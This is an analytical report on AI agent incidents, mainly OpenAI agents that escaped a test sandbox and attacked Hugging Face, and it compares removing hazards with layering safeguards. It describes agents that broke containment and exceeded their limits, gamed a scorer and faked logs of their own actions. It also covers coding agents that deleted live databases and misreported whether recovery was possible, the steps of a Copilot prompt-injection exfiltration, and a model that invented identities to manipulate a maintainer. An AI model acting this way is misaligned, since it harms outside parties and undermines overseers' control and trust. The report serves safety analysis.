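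Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. By then, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and on July 20 they connected the activity to Hugging Face. The alert that exposed the incident was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out if the agents had left its own systems alone.

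### What the agents were after

OpenAI at first said that the models had been trying to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead looking for information about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

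That finding rests partly on classifications by GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to review transcripts too long for people to read. In a sample of 100 agents, it classed about 60 as mainly focused on the scorer and about 30 as mainly focused on solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications carefully.

The agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few declined to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. None alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it. Messages from other agents could overcome hesitation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after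 another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message worked much like a prompt injection, except that it came from a fellow agent rather than an outsider.

### How each safeguard failed

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sandbox without direct internet access | Agents got out through Artifactory, which had its own connection |
| Controls on outgoing network traffic | Blocked a direct attempt on July 9; the agent then used Artifactory |
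| Separation of agents from one another | Agents left messages in Artifactory |
| Security monitoring | Raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but did not lead OpenAI to the attack while it was under way |
| Staff who could stop a test | Let the run continue after the June 27 alert |
| Repairs of July 5 and 6 | Closed the known routes; agents found another by July 8 |
| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning | Not running on these tests |
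| Hacking filters, production instructions and automatic review of actions | Off or absent during these tests |

The first three safeguards (the sandbox, the traffic controls and the separation between agents) failed because they all depended on Artifactory only delivering packages. This was a common-cause failure, and testing each safeguard alone could easily have missed it. The traffic controls, for instance, worked as intended when the agent tried to connect directly.

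On July 19, less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The monitoring might therefore have been the next safeguard to fail.

The last two rows concern safeguards that were missing. A filter that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test, so OpenAI had a good reason to turn it off. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and alerts somebody. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

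### The hazards that stayed in place

OpenAI removed the shared credential, the easiest hazard to remove, from new work on July 5 and 6. By then, agents had used it to build the first message board, and it had helped them gain administrator rights. Removing it didn't prevent a second board, because the rebuilt service still let agents create folders without it.

The Artifactory service itself was a more important hazard, because agents in separate tests could all reach it and it could reach the internet. It comes closest to a root cause in the sense defined earlier. Without it, the agents would have had no shared place to leave notes and would have had to defeat the network controls directly. Given how many other flaws they found, they might have managed that too, so removing Artifactory might not have prevented the break-in.

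Removing Artifactory was at least technically possible, since OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to it on July 20 and later took it out of that environment completely. But OpenAI also shut down ExploitGym the same day it blocked access, so this doesn't show that the tests could have run without a package service. A fixed set of packages copied into each sandbox would probably have covered many tasks, but there would have been failures whenever an agent needed something else.

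For 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), no model had ever produced a correct answer. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they had to work. Agents stuck on a task they cannot solve presumably spend more of that time looking for other ways to finish it.

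But an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved with the intended flaw. That is more than the share nobody has solved, perhaps because some agents reached the right answer in a forbidden way. Dropping all 198 unsolved tasks would remove an obvious temptation, but it would also remove any hard tasks that are solvable, which are the ones that would reveal a more capable model. Giving agents an accepted way to report a broken task and stop would have less of a downside.

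The last hazard came from training, which OpenAI found had in some cases rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high score. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site's controls didn't allow. It took full control of its machine to change the time, and was rewarded for that as well. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main research model.

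That model also trained while the first message board was running. OpenAI says these same agents found the new way to pass notes after the rebuild. Erasing the board would not have removed anything the model had learned from using it. If training did strengthen the habit, the hazard probably grew between the first sighting in late May and the restart in July. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to test such explanations, for example by removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behavior changes.

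### The case for removal

The July repairs are strong evidence for preferring to remove hazards. Responders knew that agents had taken over Artifactory and closed the routes they had found, but they had no way to list the others. The agents reached the internet again in about two days. Trevor Kletz asked of chemical plants whether the dangerous material needs to be there at all. On July 5, it would have been useful to ask the same question about Artifactory's internet connection.

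The restart also looks like a case of licensing. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated, made repairs, and resumed testing "with these mitigations in place". Wijk and colleagues report that the tests launched after the restart involved at least tens of thousands of agents. This sequence suggests that the repairs made the restart acceptable, which is more than the record shows for most companies. But if the repairs had been impossible, OpenAI might have restarted anyway after a longer delay.

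Substitution is harder to establish. OpenAI repaired a service that it could have withdrawn, but the people in charge didn't know about the message board and may never have compared the two options. They also removed one hazard, the credential. Their choice looks more like an ordinary repair under time pressure than a decision to keep a hazard because the safeguards seemed good enough.

The agents' hacking skill was a hazard that OpenAI could not remove without abandoning the test. Even someone who strictly favored removing hazards would have needed a sandbox, and would have argued about what to connect to it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

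### The case for layers

OpenAI draws nearly the opposite lesson from its own failure. Its technical report calls for defense in depth, with several independent controls for each security goal. The company supports this with tests it ran after the incident:

- With the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.
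- Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.
- The reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

These results make it plausible that the missing layers would have helped a great deal. As at Bhopal, several of the best safeguards were not running. Some of the layers that were running did work. OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection, Hugging Face's defenders ended the attack on their systems, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

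The tests are still weaker evidence than a safeguard that stopped a real attack. OpenAI ran them knowing what had happened, and says it used that hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior. It calls some of the results preliminary and says the tendency "can" drop a hundredfold, which leaves open how much it usually drops.

It is also unclear how a hundredfold reduction would have affected a group of agents that learned from one another. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left about seven. With so few agents exploring, the message board might never have formed, and the true reduction would have been larger. The reduction might also have been smaller, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the first way in, and hundreds of others joined the attack after its method reached the message board.

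OpenAI had warnings before the new alarm would have sounded. Staff saw the message board about six weeks before the break-in, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before it. A new alarm one day ahead would have helped only if people had acted on it. OpenAI doesn't claim that this alarm would have come before the agents reached the internet on July 8, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. The new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the alarm. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If that rule had been in place on June 27, it might well have stopped the run.

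Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which agents had faked the record of some of their own actions. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors use a different record. The agents do not seem to have tried to disguise their written reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring that relies on it, at least for now.

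### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has announced many changes, some complete and others in progress. The table sorts the main ones by whether they remove a hazard or guard against it.

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Taking Artifactory out of the research sandboxes | Removal |
| Locking away the main research model and ending its use | Removal |
| Barring high-risk work from the internet, including indirect routes through other services | Removal of a power, as long as the network controls hold |
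| Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still need | Some of each |
| Running risky code in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation | Safeguard |
| Using AI models to attack the company's own defenses regularly | Safeguard |
| Reading the reasoning of capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools | Safeguard |
| Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test | Safeguard |
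| Rewarding agents for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely | Attempted removal |
| Training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources | Attempted removal |

The removals most directly address the agents' escape route and the model that did most of the damage. The two separate layers of network isolation also address the common-cause failure, provided no remaining service has access through both. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run. Its later rules on pausing and releasing models are best discussed alongside other companies' rules.

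The last two rows are "attempted" removals because training changes tendencies but doesn't guarantee that they are gone. An agent that has learned to stop when a task is impossible may still keep going when a task merely looks very hard. It is also harder to check whether a tendency is gone than whether a service is still connected.

### Critics of the response

In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI treats the incident as a collection of ordinary faults to fix one at a time. OpenAI describes it as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Mowshowitz replies that impossible tasks will keep appearing by mistake, that developers make models persistent on purpose, and that security will always have gaps. He writes, "Your alignment plan must survive continuous prosaic errors, or you have no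 plan." He thinks the deeper problem is that training produced models that look for ways to cheat.

This is close to the argument for removing hazards, but nobody yet knows how to remove the hazard Mowshowitz has in mind. He doubts that OpenAI's approach of targeting bad behaviors one by one will work for long as models improve. He also warns that punishing the exploits developers catch could teach a model to use only the ones they miss, and that relying too heavily on monitoring its written reasoning could teach it to hide what it is doing. Either outcome would weaken a safeguard without removing the hazard.

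He considers it a bare minimum that production safeguards would have caught the attack. He is most alarmed that staff saw agents communicating more than once and neither stopped them nor told the people in charge. He notes that OpenAI's blog post says the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could" have. Still, he calls the planned changes better than he expected and close to the best that OpenAI could realistically do about the ordinary faults.

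Other complaints concern what outsiders can check. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected to the restrictive terms OpenAI set for the investigators, and wanted them to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to help build defenses.

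European law may not require much more disclosure in a case like this, because the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duty begins once a model is on the market.

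## Other AI agent incidents, 2025 and 2026

No other AI agent incident has a public record as full as OpenAI's, but six have enough evidence to examine what the hazard was, which safeguards failed, and what would have been lost by removing it. In two, a coding agent deleted a live database. A third involved a prompt-injection flaw in an office assistant. The other three happened during security tests, like OpenAI's, and reached people or organizations that had no part in the testing.

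### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent deleted his live database. It then told him that the database couldn't be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported, in posts that LatestLY (2025) reprinted, that it restored the data.

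Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Within days the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on unfinished code has no live data to delete. It also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode, according to Fortune (2025). Separating the databases removes the hazard. The idea is old, and Lemkin recalled that his chief technology officer's first rule was never to touch the production database. Replit could evidently have separated the databases earlier, but that doesn't show that it had considered doing so and chosen a safeguard instead.

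The second case closely resembles the hypothetical booking company. PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

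The agent used a token that PocketOS had created for a minor job but that had enough access to delete everything. Two accounts describe the token differently but are compatible. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company had created it to add and remove custom web domains, and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, describes a long-lived token on the user's machine with access to the whole account.

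Crane and Abdelwahab mainly disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a weaker token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works but apparently not which operations it can perform, so a token for managing domains in the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

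Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Afterward, the agent quoted one of these rules and listed the ways it had broken them. Crane calls this a confession, and it is good evidence that the agent had the rule. However, it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything.

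Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records and emails. Railway kept separate offsite backups in case of disaster, and it eventually recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. Without this extra layer of backups, which Crane evidently didn't know about, the loss would have been permanent.

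PocketOS doesn't fit the substitution claim, because Crane says the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. The claim is harder to rule out for Railway. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains this gap to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on April 13. Railway closed the gap within a week of the PocketOS deletion, so the change presumably didn't take much work.

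It closed only that route. A later customer, docrocket-mad (2026), reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* losing data through a command run inside the database, which left the volume in place. According to a reply in the thread, this situation lacked the safeguards that had rescued PocketOS.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 the company Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. The attacker sends the worker an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the worker later asks a related question, Copilot retrieves the email alongside confidential documents, follows the instructions, and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. The worker's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker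 without the worker clicking on anything.

Microsoft had three layers against this: a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of sites that images could load from. Aim's researchers got past the classifier by wording their instructions as if for a human reader. They got past the filter with a link format it didn't recognize, and past the list by routing the image through a Microsoft service that was on it. The layers used different techniques and shared no obvious weakness, but a patient attacker could study each one in turn.

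Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so the case shows that the layers could fail, not that their failure caused a loss. Blocking all outside images would have stopped data from leaving by this route, with little downside. Keeping strangers' emails separate from private files would have removed more of the hazard, but people buy the assistant largely to answer questions that draw on both.

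### One evaluator, several companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The outside company Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

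In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, and one had leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each step in isolation, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs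 that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might be real, but its actions barely changed.

Another of these experiments is relevant to every safeguard that consists of an instruction. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when the model had just read it, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

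The open connection was a root cause, and Anthropic agrees that isolating the tests as planned would have prevented the incidents. The model's reckless behavior was a second hazard that was harder to remove. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI attack because it relied on that reasoning and repeated the model's mistake of treating the environment as simulated.

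The company left all of those safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic writes that this is safe only if the test "is appropriately contained". The sandbox was open, but the company had trusted it enough to leave the other layers off, which is a form of licensing.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5, 2026. In a statement to CBS, it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta promised a full retrospective. The company doesn't seem to have published one. US Senator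 Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a timeline and the model's instructions, and asked whether anyone had been watching the tests as they ran.

Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures all concern the same issue Anthropic had first reported, in one test scenario whose invented company shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular also defends internet access in general, arguing that real attackers use the internet and that a test without it can understate what a model could do. That is a real drawback of removing access, but it hardly applies to Anthropic's tests, whose prompts told the models they had no access. Closing the connection there would mostly have taken time to check, in a business where customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. The PyPI task may be an exception, because if publishing a package was the intended solution,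 Irregular would have had to build a private imitation of the registry.

### The maintainer who refused

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

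In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

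This approval step worked, while the approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment with hired testers mostly failed, probably because the maintainer's job included reviewing code from strangers and the maintainer had no reason to assume it was fine. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

The exercise had no monitoring of its own, but AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

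AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Confidence in one safeguard apparently led AISI to omit another. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have removed at least part of the hazard here too.

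### The cases compared

| Case | Hazard | Safeguards that failed or were missing | Safeguards that helped | Removal that would probably have prevented it | Cost of that removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Development agent could delete live data | Code freeze | Rollback | Separate live database | An extra step before changes go live |
| Copilot | Private files, strangers' email and a way out in one assistant | Injection classifier, link filter, list of image sites | None during the demonstration | No outside images in answers | Plainer answers; other exits might remain |
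| PocketOS | All-powerful token in a readable file; instant deletion | Written rules; backups in the same volume | Offsite backups | Token kept away from the agent | An engineer handles domain changes |
| Anthropic | Live internet in a hacking test | Sandbox; filters off; no live monitoring | PyPI's removal of the package, after an hour | No internet connection | Checking every route; perhaps an imitation PyPI |
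| Meta | Live internet in a hacking test | Sandbox; others undisclosed | Undisclosed | No internet connection | Probably much the same |
| AISI | Open internet in a hacking test | Filters off; no purpose-built monitoring | Maintainer's review; security alert | Access only to approved sites | Some realism; work to list the tools agents need |

In most of these cases, removing access was a small burden compared with the damage. That supports the critics of layered safeguards. However, OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant only to deliver software packages, and a list of approved sites can contain a similar vulnerability.

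The safeguards that helped are evidence for the other side of the argument. Railway's offsite backups, PyPI's malware removal and the maintainer's review did not depend on the agent's judgment, and people outside the organization running the agent controlled all three. Most of the safeguards that failed relied on the agent to obey an instruction, or on a sandbox that nobody had checked. Even the ones that helped were better at reversing deletions than thefts, since Railway could restore a database but nobody could recall the credentials that Claude had copied.

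### What incident records cannot show

Incident records can't show whether monitoring or hazard removal fails more often, because they leave out the successes. If a monitor blocked 99 of every 100 attempted deletions and only the hundredth reached the press, press reports would include only the failure. Similarly, a company that never gave its agent the token needed for deletions would have no incident to report.

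Incident reports also rarely include the number of runs. There seems to be no public count of coding agents with access to live databases, so the Replit and PocketOS incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The security tests do have totals, but the resulting rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's first count comes to about one run in 23,500, and AISI's to one in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, AISI's figure is 9 runs in 43. Anthropic counted many kinds of test, most of them without known internet access, while AISI counted one exercise with open internet access. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

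Some incidents go unnoticed. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August and then searched 481 million transcripts. First accounts can also understate the damage. In the case involving Opus 4.7, Anthropic's July report mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, and the later assessment adds that the model deleted records.

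Other incidents get counted more than once. The OECD, which tracks AI incidents, seems to have listed Meta's twice. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the incident as causing no damage. If Irregular is right, the disclosures by Meta and Anthropic also overlap, so a problem caused by one badly chosen name looks like an industry-wide pattern. The AI Incident Database (2026) also repeats an error, reproducing an article that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Such databases, and companies that sell protection against agents, are useful sources for finding cases, but their totals are not useful for measuring how common incidents are.

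Three of the six cases come from tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are good evidence about what happens when a sandbox is the main protection. We can learn little from them about how a full set of layers performs. Anthropic found that its filters would have blocked the attacks, which helps a little, but the company already knew what the attacks looked like when it ran that test.

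Hindsight also makes removing a hazard look easier. After the deletion, one token in one file was obviously the thing to remove, but the day before it had been a forgotten credential for managing web domains. A removal can fairly be called available at the time if someone was already using it or had planned it. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions before April, AISI restricted the internet in its other evaluations, and Anthropic had intended its tests to have no internet connection, so those removals were available. Removing the invented company name was less clearly an option, since Irregular says it normally checks such names against existing companies and websites, and its initial review had not found the match.

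## Rules for deciding when safeguards are enough

Railway, AISI and Anthropic could each have removed a hazard earlier than they did, but no rule seems to have required them to consider it. AI developers' own rules mostly address instead whether a model with dangerous abilities is safe enough to release. These rules are useful for testing the licensing claim because they commit a company in advance to what its safeguards would make acceptable.

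### Three developers' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which a model needs more protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research that could speed up AI development. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards even during development. It must halt development until it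 has specified what those safeguards have to achieve. A group of senior staff recommends whether to release a model, and the company's leaders decide.

This version still seems to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026 and promised in August to revise it. The blog ailabwatch calls the High standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, since any standard would require sufficiently minimizing the risk.

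Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the decision. The policy also sets out what every developer should do at each threshold, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting those standards if other developers do not.

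Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe before releasing it to the public. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

None of the three companies requires its staff to consider removing a hazard before they add safeguards. OpenAI does let its staff cite removal, by arguing that a model lacks the skill or permissions to cause a particular harm, but they can equally argue that a monitor would catch the attempt. OpenAI also notes in its framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Developers know that they can remove hazards, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists filtering training data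 and making a model unlearn specific knowledge among the common ways to reduce risk.

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI's staff have to write down the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each one, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. They don't have to record whether removing the hazard was possible, so even a reader with the complete document might be unable to tell whether OpenAI substituted safeguards for removal or had no way to remove the hazard.

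### Safety cases

OpenAI hopes eventually to justify its training runs with safety cases. Britain made these structured arguments compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes the argument and a regulator decides whether to accept it. British operators also have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they can't easily avoid considering whether to remove a hazard.

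OpenAI's initial guidelines from September 2026 cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a finished example. Anthropic defends eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of these claims are about the safeguards, and others are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

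This layout shows how much the argument depends on the layers, which a statement that the company uses defense in depth would not. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Safety in the case Anthropic should fear most therefore depends mainly on the model not being misaligned in the first place.

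### The release of Astra

The best-documented test of the licensing claim is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it did not restart its largest run until August 28.

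By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra was a Critical model, the first it had classified that way. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

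A company is unlikely to publish a much clearer record of licensing than this. Astra kept its hacking ability, which defenders also want, and OpenAI cited the safeguards as its reason for going ahead. The delay suggests that the safeguards affected at least the timing. Nobody outside OpenAI can know what it would have done if the safeguards had failed their tests, though its framework would have required it to wait.

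OpenAI also limited exposure by first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work, with other defenders to get access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would prevent some legitimate security work. This lost work is part of the safeguards' safety tax, as is the computation used for monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the model activity it covers.

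Whether this licensing was a mistake depends on how well the layers work, and the evidence is mixed. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56 percent of the tests.

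The monitoring layer got weaker, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was therefore extending its monitoring to customers' use of a model that was harder to monitor. The overall risk may still have fallen, because OpenAI found these weaknesses by instructing Astra to hide, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol in ordinary tests.

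In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It seems to have released Astra before making that update.

### Taking frontier training offline

OpenAI's next major decision went further toward removing a hazard. In August it had announced tighter network controls, designed so that breaking into one service would not by itself give an agent internet access. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI explains in its November post on managing frontier risk that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

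OpenAI still needed safeguards after disconnecting its training environment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the new arrangement. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Removing the live connection closed the route that agents were meant to have, but software flaws could still leave others open. OpenAI therefore keeps testing the boundaries and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

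The sequence of events supports the critics of layered safeguards. OpenAI repaired its package service in July, strengthened its controls in August and took frontier training offline only after another model had reached the internet. Taking training offline in July may not have been easy, since the company says the August work alone brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the eventual move showed that frontier training could continue without a live internet connection, so a developer that now claims to need one should have to explain why.

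### Pauses and weaker promises

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training.

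It isn't clear that Anthropic's policy required this. The policy commits the company to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors. Elsewhere, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

These decisions show that company leaders sometimes stop for a visible safety problem, at least briefly, which a commenter on Wei Dai's essay doubted they would do. The pauses also fit the licensing claim, because a company that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready presumably intends to release it then, with its dangerous abilities mostly intact.

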